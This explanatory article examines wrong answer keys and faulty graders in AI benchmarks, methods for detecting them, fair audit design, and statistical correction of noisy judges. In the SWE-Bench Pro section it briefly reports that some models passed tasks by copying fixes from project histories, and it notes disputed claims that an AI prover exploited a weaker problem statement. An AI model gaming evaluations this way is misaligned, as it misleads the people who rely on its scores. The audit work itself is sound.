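A faulty grader marks a correct answer wrong even though the key is right. One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. The key gives √6P/18, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal. The benchmark's grader gave the answer no credit because it compares the written form of the two expressions.

Such rejections were common. Judging by its corrected score, GPT-5.6 Sol could answer about 78 of the 87 sound PHYBench questions, but its original score equaled only 26.5 correct answers. The original grader therefore accepted about a third of the model's correct answers. By the same calculation, the grader for PRISM-Physics accepted about a fifth.

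The cause of a recorded error determines how to fix it. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* listed faults in two problems. In one, the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI could re-grade the answers it had already collected. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so the models had answered a different question from the intended one, and Epoch AI had to rerun the problem on every model that had scored over 10%.

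The effect of wrong keys is harder to isolate on CritPt, because its official answers are secret and Artificial Analysis does not publish its verdicts on individual questions. The physicists worked out their own answers and used them to grade GPT-5.6 Sol on the 56 questions they had reviewed. The model scored 82.6% before they repaired any problem statements and 87.5% afterward, so the repairs account for only about five points of the 55-point gap between the published and corrected scores.

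The difference in questions explains little of the remaining gap. Even if every correct answer in the published score had come from those 56 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored only 40% on them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* attributes most of the gap to differences in evaluation, which fits the grader errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. This is probably right. But some of the secret official answers may also be wrong, and replacing them would have raised the score too.

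Scores also depend on how a model is run. The physicists gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools in their own CritPt runs, while the published score came from Artificial Analysis's runs. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, a test of research-level mathematics, the same model solved 90 of 100 questions when it could execute code and 68 when it could only search the web.

Some independent evidence supports the high CritPt scores. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements for its own version of the benchmark, and its model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on that version.

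The corrected benchmarks also make the model's real weaknesses easier to see. The physicists found 45 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave at most one accepted answer in four attempts. On one, it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. On another, it used a shortcut about the centre of mass of an exploding projectile, overlooking that the fragments can land at different times. Before the audit, anyone looking for such mistakes would have had to search through recorded errors that were caused by the benchmark or its grader nearly 20 times as often as by the model.

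High scores on such questions do not mean a model can do physics research. The team also tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

### The FrontierMath revision

The revision of FrontierMath shows how wrong keys can distort the apparent pace of progress. Epoch AI once estimated the error rate at about 1 in 20, though Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* gives the original estimate as 7% to 10%. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released a second version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

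| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 |

If a perfect model lost the point for each of these errors, it would have scored only about 57% on the original Tiers 1–3 and 62% on the original Tier 4. The actual limits may have been higher, since a model can sometimes guess the intended question behind a flawed problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published in April, lists a score of 52.4% on Tiers 1–3 for GPT-5.5 Pro. That may already have been close to the highest score the answer key allowed, although at the time it seemed to mean that the model could solve only about half the problems.

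The next table compares scores on the two versions of Tier 4. The original scores come from the same OpenAI announcement and agree with Epoch AI's own reports where they can be checked. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the same scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. The new scores come from Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, except GPT-5.5's, which is from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The numbers of solved problems are calculated from the scores and exclude the two public Tier 4 problems.

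| Model | Original Tier 4 | Revised Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | about 75% (31 of 41) |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.1% (13 of 48) | 59% (24 of 41) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.9% (11 of 48) | 32% (13 of 41) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% (8 of 48) | 27% (11 of 41) |

The four models stayed in the same order, but the two GPT models pulled further ahead of the other two. GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 grew from two problems to eleven. The two fixes in January had a similar effect. Only models from the GPT-5.2 family and GPT-5 Pro had solved the problem with the faulty grader, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the one with the corrected statement. Errors in a hard benchmark lower the strongest models' scores the most, because weaker models would have failed many of the same problems anyway.

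Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4, which can have added at most 12 to any model's total. GPT-5.5 gained about 14, so at least some of its gain must come from chance or from differences in how the model was run.

Within three months of the revision, Tier 4 was nearly solved. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name had solved 40 of the 41 problems (97.6%), and described the tier as saturated. By November, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* listed a best score of 100%. Without the revision, scores for models this strong might have levelled off somewhere above 60%, and observers could easily have mistaken errors in the answer key for a limit of the models.

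A score of 100% is also good evidence that the remaining keys are right. The answers are often large numbers or exact expressions, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong key by chance. It could match a wrong key that had leaked, and OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to the solutions of 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back, whereas a leak would have made its score higher on the 28. Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5.1 matched 36 of the 41 keys.

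### When the order of models changes

For two models A and B, the formula for the score gives

score of A − score of B = (1 − w)(t_A − t_B) + w(m_A − m_B).

If both models match wrong keys equally often, the last term is zero. The measured gap between them is then the gap on the sound questions multiplied by 1 − w, and their order stays the same. This is roughly what happened on FrontierMath, where wrong keys are hard to match by accident, and on HLE-Physics, where the physicists also tested three open models. The correction on HLE-Physics left the order of the six models unchanged but widened the gap between the best and the worst from 23 points to 40.

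Model B overtakes a model that is better on the sound questions if

m_B − m_A > ((1 − w)/w)(t_A − t_B).

Suppose model A is two points more accurate than model B on the questions with correct keys. If 5% of the keys are wrong, B must match those wrong keys at a rate 38 points higher than A's to tie. The required difference falls to about 11 points if 15% of the keys are wrong, and to about 5 points if 30% are. Wrong keys are therefore most likely to change the ranking when two models are close in accuracy and many keys are wrong.

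The leading models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam are close enough for wrong keys to matter. With tools, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, Claude Opus 5 63.6% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, according to OpenAI. Suppose that 15.4% of the keys are wrong, the disagreement rate the exam's makers report for all its public questions. If Fable 5.1 matched the wrong keys 9 percentage points more often than Opus 5, it could lead by 1.4 points even if the two did equally well on the other questions. Its 7.8-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would require a difference of 51 percentage points, which is much less likely.

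In the physics audit, correcting the benchmark changed which model ranked first. Kimi K3, an open model, had the highest score of the six models on the original CMT-Benchmark, at 61.5%, eight points above Claude Fable 5. After the corrections it scored 84.2%, one point below Fable 5 and three below GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader was the same throughout, so the flawed questions had probably favoured Kimi K3. With only 49 questions, though, a one-point gap is too small to show whether Kimi K3 or Fable 5 is better.

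Grader errors can distort a ranking more than wrong keys do. Most of the errors recorded in PHYBench came from the grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6 Sol by 20 points before the audit, but afterwards both scored about 90%. The grader had probably penalised GPT-5.6 Sol more heavily for the way it writes formulas.

On four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, so any wrong keys that matched its answers stayed in the set, and the comparison may favour it. Checking every question on which two models' answers differ would be fairer. When the models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so an error in the key cannot change which one scores higher.

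## Agreement among models as a way to find wrong keys

Specialists can rarely re-examine a whole benchmark, so auditors have to choose which keys to check first. They can start with questions on which many models give the same answer and the key differs. Either the key is wrong or the models share a mistake. When such a question is easy for models, the key is usually wrong.

### Twelve models against the MMLU key

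The strongest evidence comes from a preprint that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released on 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models agreed on an answer other than the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the second.

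One question is what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. That is the textbook result, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

MMLU-Redux, an earlier hand review, had already found 34 of the 63 errors, and the other 29 were new. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper behind that review, reports that some of MMLU's errors are simple slips, such as a source answer of B that the benchmark records as C. Models that are accurate on the subject are unlikely to choose the wrongly recorded answer, so the error stands out when they all agree on a different one.

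To see why agreement worked so well here, treat the key as one more vote, cast by the question's author. Suppose a question has two possible answers, authors' keys are right with probability r, and each model is right with probability p. Because models share errors, count their votes as only k independent ones. If the models all disagree with the author, the odds that they are right are

(p / (1 − p))ᵏ × (1 − r) / r.

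Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent votes, so the table uses k = 2.

| Models' competence, p | Share of keys that are right, r | Chance that the models are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 92% |
| 80% | 97% | 33% |
| 60% | 85% | 28% |
| 40% | 85% | 7% |

The first row resembles MMLU, where the models were right in at least 61 of the 69 cases, or 88%. The last two rows resemble a very hard exam. Wrong keys are more common on such an exam, which makes the models more likely to be right when they disagree with the key, but the models are also less competent on it, and that has the larger effect.

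The study also found that this method misses many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in the same set of questions, but all twelve models agreed on an answer other than the original key for only 34 of them. For the other 51 (60%), at least one model chose the wrong key or a third answer. A looser rule, such as requiring only ten of the twelve models to agree, would catch more errors but also flag more correct keys.

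### Harder questions

In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran seven reasoning models on five benchmarks and marked questions whose labels looked doubtful. They marked most because the models disagreed with the key, and a few after checking by hand.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average accuracy | Questions marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 500 | 95% | 1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 88% | 4 |
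| MMLU-Pro | 500 | 86% | 20 |
| SuperGPQA | 500 | 66% | 49 |
| MedXpertQA | 500 | 49% | 66 |

The share of doubtful questions rises from 0.2% on MedQA to 13% on MedXpertQA. Harder benchmarks may contain more wrong keys, but models also make more mistakes on them, including shared ones. The counts alone cannot show how much each factor contributes to the rise, and the paper says the counts are not error rates.

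The team checked three of the four GPQA Diamond questions by hand and found independent evidence of a wrong label for only one. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. Of these three, all seven models had agreed against the key only on the question with the wrong label, so the other two are not evidence against relying on unanimity. But one case is too few to estimate how often unanimous models are right on GPQA Diamond.

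The medical audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal had a larger sample, with 94 questions on which at least eight of twelve models agreed on an answer other than the key. The audit flagged 63% of these keys, and its second reviewer gave the models' answer on 48% of the questions. These rates are well below those for MMLU, partly because the rule was looser and half of the models were their developers' smaller ones. The reviewers were also models, so the true rates could be lower or higher.

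On Humanity's Last Exam, a panel of models often cannot reach a verdict. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system for verifying written reasoning, which certified 105 answers to questions from the exam. Nine of these answers contradicted the key. Four model judges then considered each dispute under two conditions, with at least three votes needed for a verdict. They consistently favoured the system's answer in two cases and the key in one, and the paper classes the other six as ambiguous.

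### Statistical screens

Counting votes ignores which models disagree with the key. A key that weak models match and strong models reject is more suspect than one with the reverse pattern. Psychologists have long used this idea to find bad questions in human exams.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, assume that a benchmark measures a single ability, so models that get one question right should tend to do well on the others. They look for questions where this correlation is low or negative.

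One such question, from a safety test, asked for a story about a scheming "bird" (slang for a woman) who works in technology. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better because their stories contained no harmful stereotype.

The team applied this screen to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the screen worked best, 84% of those questions had a flaw, which could be ambiguous wording or faulty grading as well as a wrong key. A question can also have a low correlation because it tests a different skill from the rest, so flagged questions still need review.

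*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses a more detailed model of the same pattern. Item response theory fits a curve to each question, showing how the chance of matching the key changes with a model's ability θ:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how steeply the curve changes. The floor c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and the ceiling d is the chance that a very strong one does. The screen fits each curve twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 0, the chance of matching the key falls towards zero as ability rises. If that version fits the results better, strong models are converging on some other answer, and the screen lists the key for review.

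In the paper, this screen used 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. The table gives the share of the 100 most suspicious keys that were wrong, leaving out questions with no single best answer.

| How the keys were ranked | Wrong among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Share of all models that reject the key | 80% |
| Share of the ten strongest models that reject it | 89% |
| Item response theory, 114 models | 98% |
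| The same, about 15 models | 85% |
| The same, about 7 models | 71% |

About half of the gain over a plain count comes from looking only at the strongest models. The other half comes from the curves, but only when there are results from dozens of models. Truong and colleagues likewise recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, since similar models add little information.

These hit rates are probably somewhat too high. GPT-5.4 supplied the reference labels after reading arguments from other strong models, so the rates partly measure agreement among models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 left the 98% unchanged, but this does not rule out mistakes that strong models share. The benchmarks were mostly school mathematics and comparisons of chatbot responses. On GPQA Diamond, the six questions the screen flagged as suspicious remain unsettled.

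The paper handled 27 questions separately because every model except the specialised scoring models had rejected the key. On inspection, 22 of the keys were wrong and the other 5 questions had no clearly better answer. So unanimous rejection of the key again pointed to a real fault every time, on mostly easy material.

A screen for wrong keys selects mostly the same items as the filters used to build hard benchmarks. Guo compared two equal-sized sets of ImageNet photographs: those whose labels 66 classifiers had the least confidence in, and those that all 66 got wrong. The labels were wrong in 58% of the first set and 61% of the second, and the sets shared 77% of their images. If a benchmark maker publishes such a set without having reviewers check it, as an auditor would, the wrong labels become part of the test.

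### Choosing what to check and choosing the answer

Auditors can use agreement among models to decide which questions an expert should re-examine, or they can adopt the models' answer as the new key. If the models agree on a wrong answer when the existing key is correct, re-examination wastes some of an expert's time, but automatic relabelling replaces the correct key with a wrong one.

For MMLU, automatic relabelling would have worked fairly well. It would have corrected 61 keys, left two questions with a wrong answer and replaced at most six correct keys. In the medical audit, it would have changed 94 keys, including 35 that the reviewers found no fault with. For another 14, the second reviewer agreed that there was a fault but did not give the models' answer.

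Sometimes the models can't supply the right label even when the key is plainly wrong. One question in the item response study asks how many apples Marin and Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The keyed answer is 150. The correct answer, 240, is not among the options, so any vote would replace one wrong answer with another.

A vote can also hide an ambiguity. In another question, James pays $15 for his first paid hour in a carriage and "twice the cost" for each hour after that. He pays for three hours. He owes $105 if the price doubles every hour, and $75 if every later hour costs $30. The key lists $75, but 107 of 134 models answered $105. Changing the key would only mark the other reasonable reading wrong, whereas an expert could rewrite or remove the question.

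*Beyond Accuracy* audited statistics exams and found that only two of the suspicious keys were wrong. The other suspicious questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to an earlier question that the models had not seen. A vote would have treated all of these cases alike.

Asking the same model again cannot replace asking an expert. In the study of unanimous answers to medical questions, Wang and colleagues told the model to argue against its own answer, and none of its 746 unanimous votes changed. When they also retrieved evidence against each answer, 14–27% of the wrong votes changed, compared with 3–6% of the right ones. The evidence helped to separate wrong votes from right ones, but most of the wrong votes stayed the same.

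### Why checking only recorded errors inflates scores

Some wrong keys match the models' answers. The methods described so far cannot find them, because they all start from disagreement between the models' answers and the key.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions about texts, such as EU regulations, that their publishers had later corrected. Of the answers that gave either the original or the corrected version, 45% gave the erroneous original. All five models gave the same version on nine questions, and on three of those it was the erroneous one.

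One of the three concerned a safety test for plastics that touch food. The regulation as first published made the test optional, a correction made it mandatory, and all five models answered that it was optional. If a question writer had relied on the uncorrected text, the answer key would contain the same mistake and the models would all be marked correct.

An audit that re-examines only a model's recorded errors is therefore one-sided. It finds the wrong keys that lowered the model's score, but not those that raised it. As before, let w be the share of wrong keys, t the model's accuracy on sound questions, u the share of miskeyed questions it answers correctly and m the share on which it matches the wrong key. If the auditors correct every wrong key that the model rejected, then

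corrected score = (1 − w)t + wu + wm,

which is wm higher than the model's true accuracy. Take w = 10%, t = 90%, u = 60% and m = 30%. The original score is 84%, the true accuracy is 87% and the corrected score is 90%. The audit has replaced an error of three points in one direction with an error of three points in the other.

Removing faulty questions usually distorts a model's score less than correcting them. In this example, the model would score 90.3% on the remaining questions, close to its 90% on sound ones. The physicists who re-graded answers marked wrong on HLE-Physics removed the questions they found faulty. If GPT-5.6 Sol matched wrong keys on ten of the 116 questions they kept, its accuracy on the other 106 was about 77%, compared with 79% on all 116.

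Checking only one model's errors can distort comparisons between models more. Suppose ten keys are wrong. Model A answers the first five of these questions correctly and matches the wrong key on the other five, while model B does the reverse. Each scores five, and each would also score five if all ten keys were correct. If auditors check only A's recorded errors, they correct only the first five keys, and A then scores ten while B scores zero.

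Unanimous disagreement with the key avoids this problem. Correcting the 61 MMLU keys adds 1.1 percentage points to each of the twelve scores and leaves their order unchanged. But this method also misses every error that could change the ranking, because the models give different answers to those questions.

Once auditors have found wrong keys by other means, they can check which models match them. In the item response study, one scoring model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the suspected wrong keys on response comparisons, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them. Auditors cannot tell which from these results alone, but the results are a good reason to distrust the model's score.

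### A fair audit

A fair audit has to include questions that the models appeared to get right:

1. Draw a random sample from the whole benchmark. Alternatively, sample recorded errors and matched answers separately, and weight the results by the size of each group.
2. Ask reviewers to answer each question before they see the key, and never show them the models' answers.
3. Settle any disagreement with the key by examining evidence, and count questions with no single correct answer separately.
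4. Rescore every model on the same corrected set.

The weighting matters because most of a strong model's answers match the key. Suppose a model matches 850 of 1,000 keys, and auditors check 100 of the matches and 100 of the 150 recorded errors. They find 3 wrong keys among the matches and 40 among the errors. At those rates, about 25 of the 850 matches and 60 of the 150 errors have wrong keys. An audit of only the recorded errors would miss almost a third of the wrong keys.

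In their blind audit, Nananukul and Kejriwal also checked 60 of the 1,448 questions that all twelve models had solved, and flagged none. With so small a sample, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%, or roughly 70 wrong keys. That would be more than the 65 questions they flagged among those that every model missed.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and their instructions affect the result. The two teams that relabelled ImageNet gave different instructions. One had people label every object from scratch, and by its labels 11.1% of the originals are wrong. The other had people accept or reject suggestions from models, and by its labels 15.7% are wrong. Guo found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. The 14% on which they disagree exceeds the first team's estimate of the error rate, so a fair audit needs at least two independent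 reviewers per question.

When specialists have little time, auditors can have them check the keys that models reject, which will correct the most errors per hour. Checking a smaller random sample of the remaining questions will show roughly how many errors are left.

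## Labels that rest on evidence other than agreement

Specialists who re-examine a disputed answer key need evidence other than one another's opinions. An external check, such as a proof, a program run or a measurement, provides that evidence. But an exact check can still test the wrong thing, and many hard questions have no check that anyone could run.

### Formal proofs

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Each question on a Lean benchmark is a formal statement, and a model earns the point if Lean accepts its proof. The benchmark's makers don't need to know the answer, so the method works even for unsolved problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection that Google DeepMind hosts, has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures.

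Checking a proof in Lean takes little effort, but translating a problem into Lean takes skill, and a mistake in the translation can invalidate the question. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 and division by zero both equal 0, so a translation that looks faithful can be false or trivially true.

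In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems counting repeats. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and proved 398 defects, such as a statement with a counterexample or with assumptions that contradict each other. Half of the defects were axioms in the files of one benchmark, ProverBench, where a model can cite them as though they had already been proved.

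Such defects can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two models had solved none of them, and after the correction one solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the original problems, and repairing them lowered the models' scores.

The checking software can have faults too. A bug in older versions of Lean let incomplete proofs pass, and at least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it.

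AI systems can help find mistranslated statements by trying to prove and disprove them. An easy proof of a famous conjecture usually means that the translation is wrong. Such attempts have helped contributors to *Formal Conjectures* fix 291 wrong translations.

Even when Lean has checked a proof, people can disagree about what it shows. After an AI system called Aristotle proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote that it had exploited a weaker version of the problem than Erdős intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the formal statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but the proof didn't use it. Both papers accept the proof and disagree only about which version of the problem it solves.

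A formal statement is most trustworthy when people wrote it before anyone had a proof, because they could not have shaped it to fit one. *Formal Conjectures* already contained statements of the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem when mathematicians announced results on them in 2026. Formal proofs checked against those existing statements then confirmed both results.

### Program tests

For coding tasks, automated tests take the place of an answer key. SWE-Bench Pro draws its tasks from the history of real software projects. A model writes code from a description of a change, and it passes if the code satisfies new tests without breaking existing features. These tests take little compute to run, but their authors wrote them to check one particular change, not every correct way of making it.

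In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for an older benchmark. OpenAI withdrew that advice in July, after an audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways:

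- **AI agents with a human decision.** Agents ran the tests, inspected the code and studied failed attempts, several times for each task. A researcher then made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- **Software engineers.** Five engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

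OpenAI put the overall share at about 30%. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular way of implementing the feature, and some descriptions left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. These faults cause correct code to fail. Other tests covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete code could pass.

The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at most 70 of those 80 points came from sound tasks and at least ten came from broken ones. Weak tests may account for some of those ten, and models may have guessed the missing requirements or already seen the solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from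 the projects' histories.

OpenAI's reviewers looked only at flagged tasks, so they could have missed faults in the other 445. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That range excludes tests that are too easy to pass. Also excluding the tasks whose main fault was weak tests lowers OpenAI's two figures to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the range.

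Programs can also check answers to mathematics problems. Liao and colleagues, for example, gave extra votes to answers that matched a program's output. But if the program's author has misread the problem, the program will confirm a wrong answer that rests on the same misreading.

### Experiments and forecasts

Some questions need a measurement. A dissection could settle how many paired tendons a bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, if the specimen is typical and the anatomist counts correctly. Comparing two research proposals is much harder, because the results would depend on who carried out the projects as well as on the ideas.

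A forecasting question gets its label when the event happens or the deadline passes. Nobody can leak the answer in advance, and collecting it takes little effort beyond waiting. But whoever writes the question has to specify exactly what counts as the event.

A single outcome is weak evidence of who forecast better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 50%. The event doesn't happen 30% of the time, and the worse forecast then scores better. Over 100 independent questions of this kind, scored by squared error, the first forecaster will score better about 98% of the time. Forecasts can therefore compare models well over many questions, but they can't provide an answer key that someone needs today.

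### Voting on parts of a problem

Models that cannot solve a whole problem may be able to solve its parts. In the earlier example of a problem with 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the whole problem only 12% of the time. With a separate majority vote over 11 attempts at each step, each vote is right about 99.97% of the time, and all 20 are right about 99.4% of the time. This takes 220 short answers.

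This works only if someone already knows the right steps, and finding them is often the hardest part of the problem. The model must also be competent at every step, since a wrong vote on one step can make the final answer wrong.

In "Simplify, Agree, Distill" (November 2026), Chen, Xiao and colleagues had a model write its own easier problems, which they call stepping stones, and used the solutions for training:

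1. The model attempts a problem eight times. If at most six attempts agree, it writes three easier related problems, such as special cases or sub-problems.
2. It attempts each easier problem eight times. The method keeps up to two on which at least six attempts agree, and drops any whose answer matches the favoured answer to the original problem.
3. A fixed copy of the model, the teacher, reads the worked solutions with their final answers removed. The model being trained sees only the original problem, and it learns to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities.

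The agreement rate averaged 0.77 on the easier problems and 0.54 on the originals, though the method had selected the originals for low agreement. The next table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column covers a similar method that gives its teacher a true solution to the original problem.

| Model and mode | Before training | Gain with stepping stones | Gain with true solutions |
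|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, extended reasoning | 74.9% | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning | 76.1% | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B, no extended reasoning | 41.0% | 13.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B, no extended reasoning | 43.6% | 22.7 points | 8.5 points |

Some of the advantage comes from differences in how the two methods were run. With identical settings, stepping stones were still 9.3 and 13.0 points ahead without extended reasoning, but with extended reasoning the two methods were within about half a point of each other.

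Claude Opus 5 then audited the easier problems that Qwen3-4B had written. It judged 78% of the problems the method kept to be well posed and correctly answered, compared with 27% of those the method rejected. The share for kept problems was 81% even where the vote on the original problem was wrong. Moving the vote to easier problems therefore gave much better labels, but about one in five of the kept problems was still faulty. That error rate is tolerable in training but far too high for an answer key.

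The stepping stones also did little to help the teacher solve the original problems. Of 804 original problems tested, the teacher solved 46% without help and barely more after reading solutions to the easier ones. One original problem is to find the sum of the fifth powers of three cosines. Its stepping stones show that the cosines add up to 0 and their squares to 3/2. The sum of the fifth powers is therefore 15/4 times the product of the cosines, but neither stepping stone gives that product.

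Correct answers to the parts of a problem establish the final answer only if the parts cover everything it depends on and someone combines them correctly. They are more useful for showing that an answer key is wrong. For example, a proposed formula is wrong if it fails for n = 3, but it may still fail on the sixth case after working for the first five.

### Looking for evidence against the consensus

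Another approach is to challenge an answer on which all the voters agree. In their study of unanimous medical answers, Wang and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence that favours other answers.
2. A search engine retrieves up to eight documents from a medical collection.
3. The model answers eight more times with these documents in view. The instructions tell it to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it.
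4. If the majority no longer gives the original answer, the consensus counts as changed.

The challenge described earlier changed 14.0–26.5% of Qwen3-8B's wrong unanimous answers across three exams, but only 3.3–5.5% of its correct ones. The content of the documents caused the difference. On MedQA, unrelated documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong answers, while relevant ones changed 12.0% even without an instruction to challenge the consensus. The challenge took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for producing the original answers.

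On MedQA, the challenge changed about 14 of the 100 wrong unanimous answers and about 27 of the 646 correct ones, so most of the answers it changed had been right. Of the roughly 705 answers it left unchanged, 86 were wrong, so the error rate among accepted answers fell only from 13.4% to 12.2%.

A changed answer is therefore a reason to send the question to an expert rather than to adopt the new answer. The method worked better when Wang and colleagues combined it with a measure of whether the eight explanations support one another. In their tests, accepting only the best-scoring 55% of unanimous answers lowered the error rate to 9.0%, but they needed questions with known answers to set the cut-off.

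The approach also depends on what the documents contain. If they have nothing on a very specialised question, the consensus goes unchallenged. If they repeat a common mistake, as the online slide about ampules did, they can strengthen a wrong consensus. Wang and colleagues did not try the challenge on MedXpertQA, where unanimous answers were least reliable.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a few good ones

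Sometimes a benchmark maker needs only an accurate total score, not a correct label for every question. A cheap judge, such as a model or a crowd of non-experts, can then mark all the answers, while experts check a small random sample to measure the judge's errors. The corrected score is

corrected score = average cheap score − average of (cheap score − true score) on the checked answers.

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts check another 200, of which the judge accepted 162. They find that 142 are right, and that the judge accepted 26 wrong answers and rejected 6 right ones. The judge therefore overstates the score by 20/200, or ten points, and the corrected score is 70%.

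Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that this estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. An older method instead estimates how often the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, and would give 69% here. They prove that the older method is less precise in large samples.

The correction can change the conclusion as well as the scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) constructs a case in which a judge favours long answers and someone tests a setting that makes answers plainer and shorter. The judge's scores show no measurable benefit, but the corrected scores show that the setting helps.

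It is harder to say how much expert work the cheap judge saves. In the example, the experts' 200 labels alone would give a score of 71% with a standard error of 3.2 points, and the correction reduces that error only to 2.8 points. More labels from the judge would hardly help, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the judge's bias, which can be estimated only from the 200 answers the experts checked.

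Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the largest possible saving. If ρ is the correlation between the cheap and true scores, the cheap scores can multiply the value of each true label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

They then proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging. In that case the factor is at most 2, so even unlimited cheap labels can at best halve the number of true labels needed. The result rests on these assumptions:

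- Every answer is either right or wrong, and the judge gives a yes/no verdict.
- The checked answers are a random sample, and the estimate must be right on average.
- The method uses only the scores, without modelling how the judge's errors depend on the question.
- The judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right.

The saving can be much smaller than half. Suppose a model gets 170 of 200 questions right, and the judge accepts 145 of those answers and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge is right 80% of the time, but ρ² is only about 0.10, so 200 true labels combined with the judge's labels give about the same precision as 222 true labels alone. The plain correction would be less precise than the experts' labels alone. Dorner and colleagues therefore use a weighted average of the two estimates. With the best weight, this average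 is never less precise than the experts' labels alone.

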